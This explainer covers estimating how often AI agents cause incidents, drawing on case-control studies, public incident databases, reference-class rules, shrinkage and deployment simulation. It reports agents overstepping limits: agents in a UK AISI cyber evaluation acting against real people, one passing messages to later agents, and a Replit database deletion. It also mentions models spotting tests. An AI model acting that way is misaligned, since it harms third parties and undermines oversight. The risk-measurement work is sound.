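If the 1.96 is treated as a risk ratio, a hidden factor that made both curiosity and probing about 3.3 times as likely could account for the whole association. At the lower end of the interval, 1.4 times would be enough. This possibility matters to someone who plans to prevent probing by locking files. A forecaster doesn't need the association to be causal, because a feature that merely accompanies the cause still predicts incidents as long as the two keep occurring together.

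### Case-control reasoning

An operator often has a file of past incidents but no labels for other sessions. Epidemiologists who study rare diseases have a similar problem, and they use *case-control studies*. These compare how often some feature occurs in people who have the disease (the cases) and in a sample of people who don't (the controls).

For the fleet, the cases are the 200 incidents, and the controls could be 10,000 random sessions without an incident. Software can extract the two features from the logs. Reviewers hardly need to check the controls, since 10,000 random sessions would contain only about two incidents.

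| | With the features | Without the features |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 60 | 140 |
| Controls | 19 | 9,981 |

The *odds ratio* divides the odds of having the features among cases by the odds among controls:

odds ratio = (60 / 140) / (19 / 9,981) ≈ 225

When incidents are rare, the odds ratio is close to the relative risk, which is 214 in the full fleet. The odds ratio estimate is rough because only 19 controls have the features, and its 95% interval runs from about 130 to 390. Still, about 10,000 sessions are enough for the operator to learn that these features raise the risk more than a hundredfold.

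The study does not measure how likely an incident is. Cases make up 2% of its sessions only because the analyst chose to draw 10,000 controls. *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) used the same logic on language models' answers to mental health questions, matching each failed answer with up to ten similar prompts that had not led to a failure. When every failure has ten controls, 1 answer in 11 is a failure, about 9%, however often the model fails.

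Turning the comparison into a probability takes Bayes' theorem and one more number:

P(incident | features) = P(features | incident) × P(incident) / P(features)

Of the 200 cases, 60 have the features, so P(features | incident) is 30%. P(features), estimated from the controls, is about 0.2%. The base rate, P(incident), must come from another source, such as a sample of the whole fleet. With the true base rate of 0.02%, P(incident | features) is 0.30 × 0.0002 / 0.002 = 3%.

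The next table shows how much the base rate matters by comparing three possible fleets. Each fleet has 1,000,000 sessions, and the 2,000 sessions with the features contain 30% of its incidents.

| Incidents in the fleet | Base rate | Expected controls with the features, out of 10,000 | Rate over similar sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.002% | 20 | 0.3% |
| 200 | 0.02% | 19 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 17 | 15% |

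A case-control study would look almost the same in all three fleets, even though the probability it is meant to help estimate varies by a factor of 50.

The cases also have to be a fair sample of incidents. Suppose the operator notices 90% of incidents in similar sessions, because a missing database is hard to overlook, but only 30% of the others. Its file then holds 54 incidents with the features and 42 without, and the odds ratio triples to about 675 because the operator was three times as likely to notice incidents in similar sessions.

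### Why public incident lists cannot supply the base rate

A forecaster with no sample of the fleet may look for a base rate in public incident lists. The AI Incident Database had 6,173 reports in May 2026, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026). Anyone can submit a report, and people review it.

Before an event reaches such a list, someone must notice the harm and connect it with an AI system, a journalist must usually write about it, and someone must submit the article. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, said in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) that journalists cover only some incidents and that not all of those reach the database. He also attributed part of the recent rise in reports to closer media scrutiny.

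The filters let some kinds of event through much more easily than others. Mengesha and colleagues find that news-based databases over-represent acute, dramatic events reported in English. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children, gives emotional dependence on a chatbot and subtle persuasion as examples of what is missed, since both build up slowly and rarely produce a single reportable event. Every record in that collection came through an adult third party, such as a journalist, litigant or regulator, so none is a child's own account. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies.

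These biases also change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two that work in opposite directions. Public attention to AI produces more reports, while familiarity makes each failure less newsworthy. The paper says under-reporting is probably much stronger, but it doesn't measure either effect, so a forecaster can't assume that they cancel out.

Suppose 10 of the invented fleet's incidents reached a public database. If half of all incidents go unreported, the fleet had 20. If 95% do, it had 200, and if 99% do, it had 1,000. These are the three fleets in the table above, so a forecaster who knows only that between 50% and 99% of incidents go unreported can only say that the rate over similar sessions is between 0.3% and 15%. *Quantifying Automation Risk* proposes bounds of this kind for unreported incidents, and they widen as the unreported share grows.

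Even a complete list of incidents would lack a denominator, and often it isn't clear which tool's use to count. Booth reports that more than a third of the incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer. According to Atherton, this is because when a scam circulates on Facebook, reports implicate Meta and leave out the tool the scammer used.

New laws will help regulators more than outside forecasters. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, but it doesn't require the authorities to pool or publish the reports. California's law covers only a few frontier developers and the most serious events, and it doesn't require public disclosure. McGregor pointed out that data about safety failures can also matter for product liability, so companies have little reason to volunteer more. *Quantifying Automation Risk* concludes that the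 most direct way to get denominators is to work with the organisations that deploy the systems and use their audit data.

### Testing a public list against mandatory reports

Autonomous vehicles are a rare case where a public list of incidents can be checked against a fuller record. California requires companies that test these vehicles to report every collision within ten days and penalizes those that don't. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compared these reports with the AI Incident Database's entries on autonomous vehicles.

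The paper borrows the idea of phases from epidemic surveillance. It sorted each month into one of six, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion", according to the level and trend of incidents. It did this once with the database and once with California's reports, from January 2019 to February 2025. (The paper counts 85 months, although those dates span 74.) The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. *Cohen's kappa* expresses agreement beyond chance on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

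kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.062

That is very close to no agreement, but some of the disagreement was unavoidable. The database had no incidents in 46 of the months, which put them in the phase "no evidenced occurrence". California recorded at least one collision every month, so its reports could never produce that phase. The sources agreed in about 13 of the remaining 39 months, or a third, compared with roughly a fifth expected by chance. Their coverage also differs somewhat, because the database includes incidents outside California and ones involving Teslas under human supervision.

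The monthly counts avoid the problem of phases, but they also match poorly. Their correlation was 0.123, and allowing for delays of up to six months in either direction never made it statistically significant. The database is therefore a poor guide to when collisions were frequent.

The paper presents expert judgement as more promising. Its authors read the database entries with knowledge of the industry and picked out events such as the robotaxi company Cruise's expansion in California in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. The conference abstract describes this as recovering boundaries that the statistical methods had not detected. This is weaker evidence than the statistical comparison, because the authors did the reading themselves rather than testing an independent panel. They also acknowledge that it identifies changes in deployment, not in underlying risk. A forecaster could use it to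 learn when more cars were on the road, but not how often each car crashed.

### What the Agent Incident Registry can support

*The Agent Incident Registry* also states that none of its counts estimates incidence (how often new events occur) or prevalence (how common they are). The counts depend on who publishes, and companies seldom report the safeguards that worked. The registry cites as a precedent NASA's voluntary aviation reporting system, which also carries a warning against using it to estimate total frequency.

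Its own figures show why the warning is needed. Of the 336 records in which a generative agent acted, 24% involved real harm to someone. Removing the ten largest sources raises that share to 40%, although the agents behaved no differently.

The share with real harm is 8% for assistants and 54% for fully autonomous agents, which could easily pass for a relative risk of more than 6. But both percentages depend on how the events became public:

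| | Assistants | Fully autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations | 76 records, 1 with real harm | 26 records, 2 with real harm |
| Attacks and failures in real use | 7 records, 6 with real harm | 33 records, 30 with real harm |
| Share of all records with real harm | 8% | 54% |

Most of the records about assistants come from researchers, who usually demonstrate a weakness without hurting anyone. Among attacks and failures in real use, the shares are 86% and 91%. Autonomous agents may well be more dangerous, but we can't tell from these records because the registry has cases and no controls.

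Past incidents are still useful for choosing which features of a session to record. The Replit deletion, for example, gives an operator reason to record whether a session has write access to live data. The operator can then count how often its own sessions with that access go wrong.

### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

Some incident reports include a denominator. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations had acted without authorisation against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, so 8% of runs had an incident.

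That share comes from a test under conditions that ordinary deployments rarely combine. AISI had given the agents open access to the internet and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task seem impossible to solve without going beyond its scope. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

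Even within the test, 8% is an average over models with very different incident rates. Nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 contained an incident, compared with 1 of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 with the other five models. The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity.

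AISI rightly counted every run in this evaluation, including the 112 without an incident, but it published the count because incidents had occurred, which is another, less obvious form of selection. If it had also run 20 evaluations of the same size without an incident, the rate over all 21 would be 0.4%. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour, and the results could show how unusual this one was.

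The 8% might have been a reasonable starting point for a laboratory repeating the same test with the same models and settings. It is already out of date for AISI, because AISI is tightening internet access and adding live monitoring.

### When the narrow rate is the right one

The rate over similar sessions is the right one for forecasting a session already known to share the features of past incidents. If a customer is about to ask the hypothetical agent to tidy up a live database, the chance of an incident is about 3%, not the fleet-wide rate of 0.02%.

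This makes the narrow rate suitable for deciding where to add a safeguard. Suppose the company requires a person to approve the agent's plan, which takes five minutes per session, and that the approver catches every incident. Approving plans for similar sessions would take 167 hours and prevent 60 incidents, which is less than 3 hours per incident. For all the other sessions, it would take about 590 hours per incident. The safeguard is therefore much easier to justify for similar sessions, but the company will need some other protection against the remaining 140 incidents.

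The operator must know a session's features when it makes the forecast. It can see write access before the session starts and a request to tidy up in the first instruction. If a feature appears only partway through, as when the agent opens a table of customer records, the rate applies to sessions that have reached that point, and the operator can't use it to decide which sessions to allow.

A successful safeguard also makes the old rate obsolete. If approval cut the incidents among similar sessions from 60 to 6, the rate in those sessions would fall to 0.3%. The rest of the fleet would still have 140 incidents, about 96% of the new total. Investigators who kept searching for the original two features, perhaps because those incidents were the easiest to recall, would be studying a problem the company had mostly solved.

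## Combining a broad population with a narrow one

The 3% rate over similar sessions is based on 60 incidents, but many narrow populations have far fewer. Suppose a new customer has run the hypothetical agent for 40 sessions and had an incident in one of them, a rate of 2.5%. The company's existing customers have had 100 incidents in 50,000 agent sessions, a rate of 0.2%. The company wants to estimate the rate for the new customer's next sessions.

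Narrowing a population makes it fit the case better but leaves fewer incidents to count, which makes the rate less certain. The 2.5% rate describes the right customer, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.06% to 13%. The 0.2% rate has a much tighter interval, about 0.16% to 0.24%, but it describes other customers.

### Rules for picking one population

Reichenbach's rule was to use "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, objected that its two aims conflict, since narrowing the class tends to make its statistics less reliable. The rule doesn't specify how reliable the statistics must be. An analyst who requires at least ten incidents will forecast 0.2% for the new customer, while one who accepts a single incident will forecast 2.5%. Reichenbach knew this and thought practical considerations often settle the choice.

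The philosopher Henry Kyburg offered a more exact test. As Thorn explains in *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, Kyburg stated each rate as an interval and kept the broad population's rate whenever its interval lay entirely inside the narrow population's. The interval for existing customers lies inside the new customer's, so the forecast is the existing customers' rate of 0.2%. For the similar sessions, the narrow interval of 2.3% to 3.8% excludes the fleet's rate of 0.02%, so the narrow rate applies.

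Both answers are sensible, but in the first case the new customer's incident doesn't affect the forecast, which would still have been 0.2% if all 40 sessions had passed without incident. Thorn argues that Kyburg's test gives wrong answers in some cases. Wallmann also finds its results unreasonable and proposes treating the narrow data with Bayesian methods instead.

A rule that favours narrow classes also has to exclude artificial ones. For example, one could define a class as the customer's next session plus the fleet's 200 sessions with incidents. This class is small, contains the customer's next session, and has an incident rate of almost 100%. Thorn calls such classes gerrymandered and notes that someone can construct one for any case.

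Salmon turned Reichenbach's rule around and recommended the *broadest* class that is homogeneous. A class is homogeneous if no feature divides it into parts with different rates, counting only features that one can check without knowing the outcome. In symbols, a feature is relevant if:

P(incident | class and feature) ≠ P(incident | class)

His example was the chance that John Smith will live another ten years. Age, sex, occupation and health are relevant, so the class might be forty-two-year-old American male steeplejacks with advanced lung cancer. Limiting it to those with blue eyes would discard data over an irrelevant trait. Ruling out such narrowing improves on Reichenbach's rule, which doesn't explicitly forbid it.

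In practice, the analyst has to judge from limited data whether a feature is relevant. If the new customer's true rate were 0.2%, its first 40 sessions would still contain at least one incident about 8% of the time. An analyst who treats anything above 5% as plausible luck will keep the customer in the broad class and forecast 0.2%, while one who uses a 10% threshold will separate it and forecast 2.5%. The choice of threshold is a statistical convention, yet it changes the forecast more than twelvefold.

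Salmon also conceded that two equally broad homogeneous classes can give different probabilities for the same event. He imagined an urn from which a quarter of the prime-numbered draws and three-quarters of the even-numbered draws are red. The second draw belongs to both classes, and because 2 is the only even prime, no other draw does, so further draws can't settle its probability.

### Letting a statistical criterion choose

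Cheng (2009) argued in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* that choosing a reference class is the same problem as choosing a statistical model. In a lawsuit, for example, a woman who developed cancer after a chemical spill has to show that the spill doubled her risk. She will want to compare herself with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer, while the defendant will point out that she smokes. A class that is too narrow treats random noise as a pattern, as an overly complex model does, and a class that is too broad misses a real pattern.

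Statisticians have criteria for this, which reward a model for fitting the data and penalise it for complexity. Akaike's information criterion (AIC) is a common one, and lower scores are better:

AIC = 2 × (number of estimated rates) − 2 × ln(likelihood)

For the new customer, the choice is between one rate for everybody and a separate rate for this customer. The separate rate improves the fit term by 3.2, more than the AIC penalty of 2 for an extra rate, so it has the better AIC and the forecast is 2.5%. Under the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is about as widely used, the penalty for each extra rate is the logarithm of the sample size. With 50,040 sessions the penalty is 10.8, so the single rate has the better BIC and the forecast is 0.2%.

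The two criteria agree when the evidence is strong. Giving the similar sessions their own rate improves the fit by about 504, far more than either criterion's penalty for the extra rate. They disagree about the new customer, so the analyst has to choose between them, which is hardly easier than choosing a class. Using AIC here would mean relying on a rate based on a single incident, although AIC seems the natural choice for a forecaster because it is designed for good prediction.

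Cheng claimed only that the criteria can be used to pick the better of two proposed classes, but nobody knows how to find the best one. Comparing proposals is enough in court, where each side proposes a class. A forecaster working alone has to think of the candidates, and the criteria won't show whether a good one is missing.

Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, replied that the criterion is workable but is only one of several credible options. His own, simpler advice is to find the features that correlate with the outcome, drop any that duplicate others, and use the class of cases that share all the remaining features, provided that it is large enough for a reliable estimate. If it is too small, the analyst has to combine the rates of wider classes, and Franklin considered how to do this an unsolved problem.

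### Shrinkage

When one class contains the other, there is a good way to combine them. *Shrinkage* moves the rate of a small population towards the rate of a larger one, called its parent. If the parent rate is *m*, and the narrow population has *x* incidents in *n* sessions, then:

estimate = (k × m + x) / (k + n)

The *prior weight*, *k*, is the number of imaginary sessions at the parent rate that the formula adds to the *n* real ones. With *k* = 500 and a parent rate of 0.2%, the imaginary sessions contain 1 incident. Adding the new customer's 1 incident in 40 sessions gives 2 in 540, or 0.37%.

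The same formula can also be written as a weighted average of the two rates:

estimate = [n / (n + k)] × (x / n) + [k / (n + k)] × m

| Prior weight *k* | Weight on the customer's own 2.5% | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44% | 1.2% |
| 500 | 7% | 0.37% |
| 5,000 | 0.8% | 0.22% |

If *k* is zero, the estimate is the raw 2.5%, and as *k* grows it approaches 0.2%. The rules for picking one population can give only these two values. With shrinkage, the customer's own record gains weight gradually as it runs more sessions, and the two rates count equally once it has run *k* sessions.

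The right value of *k* depends on how much customers really differ. If they all have nearly the same true rate, one incident in 40 sessions is mostly bad luck, and *k* should be large. If some are far more dangerous than others, the incident is a sign that this may be one of them, and *k* should be small. The usual way to make this exact is to assume that the true rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Bayes' theorem then gives the shrinkage formula, and *k* depends on the standard deviation *s* of the true rates:

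k = m(1 − m) / s² − 1

### Estimating *k* from comparable strata

Past strata can supply *s*. Suppose the 50,000 agent sessions came from 20 customers with 2,500 each, and the customers had these numbers of incidents:

0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 8, 10, 12, 15, 20

The mean is 5 and the variance is about 30. Some of that variance is luck. For rare, independent incidents, the variance due to luck is about equal to the mean, so it would be 5 even if all the customers had the same true rate. The remaining 25 reflects real differences. Its square root is 5 incidents per 2,500 sessions, so *s* is 0.2%:

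k = 0.002 × 0.998 / 0.002² − 1 ≈ 500

This makes 0.37% the best of the three estimates in the table. An analyst who skipped the subtraction would mistake chance for real differences and set *k* too low. Incidents that come in bursts have a similar effect, because one faulty permission that causes five incidents makes a customer's risk look higher than it is.

Twenty customers are a small sample for estimating how much rates vary between customers. Without the customer that had 20 incidents, *k* would be about 740, the parent rate 0.17% and the new customer's estimate 0.29%. The new customer's true rate is also uncertain. Under the beta assumption with *k* = 500, it has a 95% chance of lying between about 0.04% and 1.0%, a wide range but much narrower than 0.06% to 13%.

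The strata used to estimate *k* must be comparable with the narrow population. The 20 customers provide a fair estimate of *k* for a twenty-first customer but a poor one for the similar sessions, because the investigators selected those sessions expecting them to be dangerous. Shrinking the sessions' 3% rate with *k* = 500 would lower it to 2.4% and reduce the forecast for the next 2,000 such sessions from 60 incidents to 49. The 3% rate needs little or no correction, because it comes from a later period than the one used to choose the features.

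Shrinkage also requires choosing a parent population. If the company shrank the new customer's rate towards the whole fleet's 0.02% and kept *k* at 500, the estimate would be 0.20% instead of 0.37%. Agent sessions are the better parent here because the new customer uses the agent, but choosing a parent is itself a reference class problem. This choice matters less than the original one, because the parent's influence on the estimate decreases as the customer runs more sessions.

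### Averaging several rates

More simply, forecasters often compute a rate for each of several plausible populations and average the rates, weighting each by how well its population seems to fit. This is useful when the populations don't nest, or when there are no comparable strata from which to estimate *k*.

A forecaster can average the probabilities directly, or average their log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and convert the result back to a probability. For rare events, averaging the log-odds is close to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities. With equal weights, rates of 1% and 10% average to 5.5% as probabilities and 3.2% through log-odds.

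One argument for averaging log-odds rather than probabilities is that errors in rates are usually multiplicative. If the true rate is 1%, a source that overstates it threefold gives 3% and one that understates it threefold gives 0.33%. Averaging the log-odds gives 1.0%, while averaging the probabilities gives 1.7%, because the higher figure dominates. Averaging log-odds is also consistent with updating by Bayes' theorem. If new evidence multiplies the odds of an incident by ten, the forecaster gets the same answer whether they average before or after updating, whereas with probabilities the order can change the answer.

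*Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another, and doesn't know which to trust. If exactly one of them is right, and each is equally likely to be, the chance of the event is 5.5%. The choice between averaging probabilities and averaging log odds matters when a deployment may turn out to be one of two very different things. Suppose a new customer is equally likely to use the agent like the fleet in general, with an incident rate of 0.02% per session, or entirely for tidying live databases, with a rate of 3%. Over 2,000 sessions, the company should expect about 30 incidents on average, whereas averaging the log odds would predict about 5.

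Averaging log-odds is suitable when the populations give several noisy estimates of the same rate, while averaging probabilities is better when the analyst is choosing between competing descriptions of the deployment. Before averaging log-odds, the analyst has to shrink any rate of zero toward a positive value, because the log-odds of zero are minus infinity and a single small population without incidents would pull the whole average down to zero.

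### When averaging is wrong

Nested populations reuse the same incidents. Suppose a forecaster wants the rate for a session that has write access to a live database and begins with a request to tidy up, and collects these three rates:

| Population | Sessions | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agent sessions | 50,000 | 100 | 0.2% |
| Agent sessions with write access to a live database | 10,000 | 80 | 0.8% |
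| Similar sessions | 2,000 | 60 | 3% |

Averaging the three rates equally gives 1.3% using probabilities and 0.8% using log-odds. These averages predict 27 and 16 incidents in 2,000 sessions with both features, but the rate measured on such sessions predicts 60. The three rates are not independent, because all 60 incidents in the last row are also counted in the other two. They make up three-quarters of the 80 incidents in sessions with write access. The other 8,000 sessions with write access had only 20 incidents, a rate of 0.25%, and they provide little information about a session with both features. Adding more broad populations would lower the average further without adding any information about the session.

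Overlapping populations are harder, because each has incidents that the other lacks. Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem*, proposed a formula for a case that belongs to two classes with rates *r*₁ and *r*₂ when there are no data on their overlap:

r = r₁r₂ / [r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)]

In his example, 60% of the residents on one side of a building own a car, and so do 40% of those on the third floor. The formula gives a resident in both groups a 50% chance of owning one.

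The formula works badly for rare incidents. For a session in the invented fleet that is both flagged and similar, it combines 1.5% and 3% into 0.05%, which is lower than either. This happens because the formula treats 50% as neutral, so it counts both rates as evidence against an incident, although they are strong evidence for one in a fleet with a base rate of 0.02%. Dividing the product of the two odds by the odds of the base rate corrects for this, but gives about 70%. This correction assumes that the flag and the features are independent, both among sessions with an incident and among those without. If the overlap held 500 sessions, as supposed earlier, its true rate would have to be between 2% and 12%, so the results of both formulas are far outside the possible range.

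Averaging also fails when a known feature determines the answer. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* recounts how a white woman at a Washington club mistook a Black historian, who was a member, for an attendant and handed him her coat check. Most of the attendants were Black and few members were, but every attendant wore a uniform and he did not. Because she could see his clothes, the proportions of Black members and staff were irrelevant, and giving them even a small weight was a mistake.

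An agent with read-only access is a similar case. It can't delete database records, however often other agents do, so the forecaster should set the rate for that kind of incident to zero, provided the restriction works. The new customer's one incident may also have a known cause. If it came from a faulty permission that the company has since repaired, the 2.5% describes the system before the repair. If the fault remains and causes an incident every time a weekly task runs, even 2.5% may be too low.

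### Reporting a range

When several populations remain plausible, a forecaster can report the range of rates they give. Thorn discusses work by Kyburg and Choh Man Teng along these lines, and his earlier article on direct inference gives a simple case. If all we know is that something belongs to one class with a rate of 0.4 and another with a rate of 0.6, it seems reasonable to put its probability between the two. This can fail for rare incidents, as the flagged and similar sessions show, because two warning signs together may imply a higher rate than either does alone. The range therefore summarizes the candidate rates and may not contain the true one.

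The range should include only populations that the forecaster can defend. The target must belong to the population, the features that place it there must be visible before the outcome, and the forecaster should have accepted the population before seeing its rate. The flagged rate of 1.5% fails the first test for the new customer, because nobody knows yet which of its future sessions the monitor will flag. For this customer, a defensible range might run from 0.2%, the rate for all agent sessions, to 1.2%, the estimate for *k* = 50. The upper end would suit an analyst who thinks the customer's work differs a lot from that of the other 20 customers.

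More data can narrow the range, but slowly when incidents are rare. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* describes a procedure that collects the cases on which two models' predictions differ, checks them against the outcomes, and corrects whichever model is wrong, repeating this until the models rarely differ. About 34,000 cases are enough to bring two reasonably accurate models within 5 percentage points of each other on 95% of cases. But the rates considered for the new customer are all below 5%, so they already agree that closely. By the same formula, agreement to within 0.1 points would take more than a billion sessions.

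Fortunately, the forecaster may not need to narrow the range, because what matters is whether the decision changes within it. Suppose the company is considering whether a person should approve the agent's plan before each of the new customer's sessions. As before, approval takes five minutes and catches every incident. It is worthwhile if the incident rate is above this break-even rate:

break-even rate = cost of approving one session / cost of one incident

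If an incident loses the company 50 hours of work, the break-even rate is 5 minutes divided by 50 hours, or 0.17%. The whole range from 0.2% to 1.2% is above that, so the company should require approval and doesn't need to settle on a value of *k*. If an incident loses it 20 hours, the break-even rate is 0.42%, which falls inside the range, so whether to require approval depends on the choice of population.

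The company could then require approval for the next 200 sessions, which would take 17 hours, and count any incident that the approver prevents as a near miss. If there were none, the estimate would fall to 0.38% with *k* = 50 and 0.27% with *k* = 500. Both are below 0.42%, so the company could stop requiring approval. With a second incident, the estimates would be 0.72% and 0.41%, so the decision would still depend on the choice of *k*.

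If the company has to make a permanent decision now, it can compare the time lost to each possible mistake. Requiring approval when the true rate is 0.2% wastes about 2.6 minutes per session. Not requiring it when the true rate is 1.2% loses about 9.7 minutes per session. If those are the only two possible rates, approval is worthwhile as long as the higher one has at least about a 21% chance of being right.

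## Applying a measured rate to a new deployment and checking the forecast

An incident rate measured on past sessions may not hold for future ones, because the company may replace the model, users may ask for different things, and the model may get different tools. The invented fleet, which had 100 incidents in 50,000 agent sessions, illustrates how some of these changes can raise the rate while others lower it.

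Suppose a new version of the agent halves the incident rate in every kind of session. Customers then ask it to tidy up live databases in 6,000 sessions instead of 2,000, and the extra 4,000 replace sessions without write access. Finally, the company gives the agent write access to live databases in 10,000 more sessions.

| Changes so far | Expected incidents in 50,000 agent sessions | Incident rate |
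|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.2% |
| New version | 50 | 0.1% |
| New version, more tidying of live databases | 109 | 0.22% |
| New version, more tidying, more write access | 119 | 0.24% |

The new version is half as likely to cause an incident on any given task, but the old rate of 0.2% would still be too low a forecast. Reweighting the strata can adjust the forecast for the new requests and wider access, but not for a tool that nobody has used yet, such as a connector that lets the agent make payments.

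Replacing the model can change a rate a lot. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) found hateful content in 11.4 of every 100,000 ChatGPT responses with GPT-5, 38.0 with GPT-5.1, 17.8 with GPT-5.2 and 39.0 with GPT-5.4. Newer models can be less safe in other respects too. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users had asked for in coding tasks, although it seldom did so.

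### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Old logs contain no sessions with a new model, so its rate has to come from somewhere else. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, had the new model answer real messages that users had sent to the old one. Their method, *Deployment Simulation*, has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
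2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, then count the responses that show it. The share of such responses is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real traffic and compare the rates.

The simulation changes the model, keeps the users' requests as they were, and imitates the tools as closely as it can. The unit of exposure is a single response. The old model wrote all the earlier answers in each conversation, so the simulation can't show how the conversation would have developed over several turns with the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

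The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer. GPT-5 Thinking graded the conversations for 20 categories, ranging from harassment to lying about tool use.

Williams and colleagues left out users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. They also left out temporary chats, employees' chats, conversations with file attachments, the enterprise version of ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex, and all traffic from other companies' software. The rates therefore describe consumer chat. A firm that builds its own product on the same model is outside the reference population and should not apply these rates to that product.

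Forecasts of this kind also cannot cover very rare behaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages. Chatterji and colleagues reported a volume of 18 billion messages a week for July 2025, at which a behaviour at that limit would occur about 90,000 times a week.

### Random openings against difficult ones

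The study compared three ways of forecasting GPT-5.4's rates. Deployment Simulation used a random sample of conversation openings. Challenging Prompts, a test set that OpenAI uses in its published safety reports, used real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The simplest forecast assumed that each rate would be the same as GPT-5.2's.

GPT-5.4 failed much more often on Challenging Prompts than in real traffic, and the ratio varied by category. For sexual content, it failed on 6.7% of the test prompts and 0.11% of real traffic, a roughly 60-fold difference. For violence, the rates were 16.9% and 0.014%, a roughly 1,200-fold difference, so no single conversion factor would correct both test rates.

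Such a test may still show whether a behaviour is becoming more or less common. For the nine categories with Challenging Prompts, Williams and colleagues compared the predicted and actual directions of change over three releases. They focused on the 13 cases in which the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

| | Deployment Simulation | Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Changes of at least 1.5 times, three releases | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
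| All changes, three releases | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |
| All changes, GPT-5.4 only | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change, but the real rate moved each time. Without those three cases, Challenging Prompts scores 7 of 10 against 9 of 10 for the other method, and a gap of two cases is too small to establish a difference. The ties still show a weakness in the test, which can't detect a change in either direction once every model passes.

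The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports these results as 92% and 54% without giving the counts. The 92% pools GPT-5.4 with two releases that the team analysed in retrospect, but *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a forum post that summarises the paper, presents it as a finding about GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation was right about all four large changes and Challenging Prompts was right about two.

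A model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or tests. It labelled 5.4% of real traffic, 5.1% of simulated traffic, and 98.9% to 100% of conventional tests, such as exam questions and coding benchmarks, as tests. This is a reason to prefer replayed conversations to invented ones, but it doesn't explain why Challenging Prompts had poorer results. Those prompts also come from real use, and the comparison didn't include them.

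Difficult prompts remain useful for finding out how a model fails under pressure. In *GPT-5.6*, the commentator thezvi welcomed OpenAI's greater emphasis on production traffic for offensive content, caring less about whether someone can provoke such content than about how often it appears. This emphasis seems right for hateful remarks, but it would be a poor policy for help with weapons, where one success by a determined user could matter more than the average.

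### Scoring a forecast of a rare event

Predicting a direction is easier than predicting a rate, and it isn't enough for someone who has to plan for a number of incidents. Williams and colleagues scored the predicted rates in two ways. The simpler is the *multiplicative error*, the larger rate divided by the smaller:

multiplicative error = max(forecast / actual, actual / forecast)

A forecast of 10 per 100,000 has an error of 2 whether the actual rate is 5 or 20. This is easy to understand, but it fails when the count is zero, because the ratio is then infinite. The usual repair, *Jeffreys smoothing*, adds half an incident to the count and one case to the exposure:

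smoothed rate = (K + ½) / (N + 1)

Even with this fix, the multiplicative error doesn't account for chance. Suppose a forecaster predicts a rate of 0.02% for a firm with 5,000 sessions, or 1 expected incident, and the firm has none. The smoothed actual rate is about 0.01%, so the forecast is off by a factor of 2. But even if the forecast were exactly right, the firm would have no incidents 37% of the time.

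The *binomial log-likelihood* deals with this by asking how probable the observed count was under each forecast. For a forecast rate *p* and *K* incidents in *N* sessions, the penalty is:

penalty = −[K × ln(p) + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)]

Lower is better. The next table compares the forecast of 0.02% with a rival forecast of 0.1%, for the same 5,000 sessions.

| Incidents observed | Penalty for 0.02% | Penalty for 0.1% | Better forecast |
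|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.02%, clearly |
| 2 | 18.0 | 18.8 | 0.02%, slightly |
| 5 | 43.6 | 39.5 | 0.1%, clearly |

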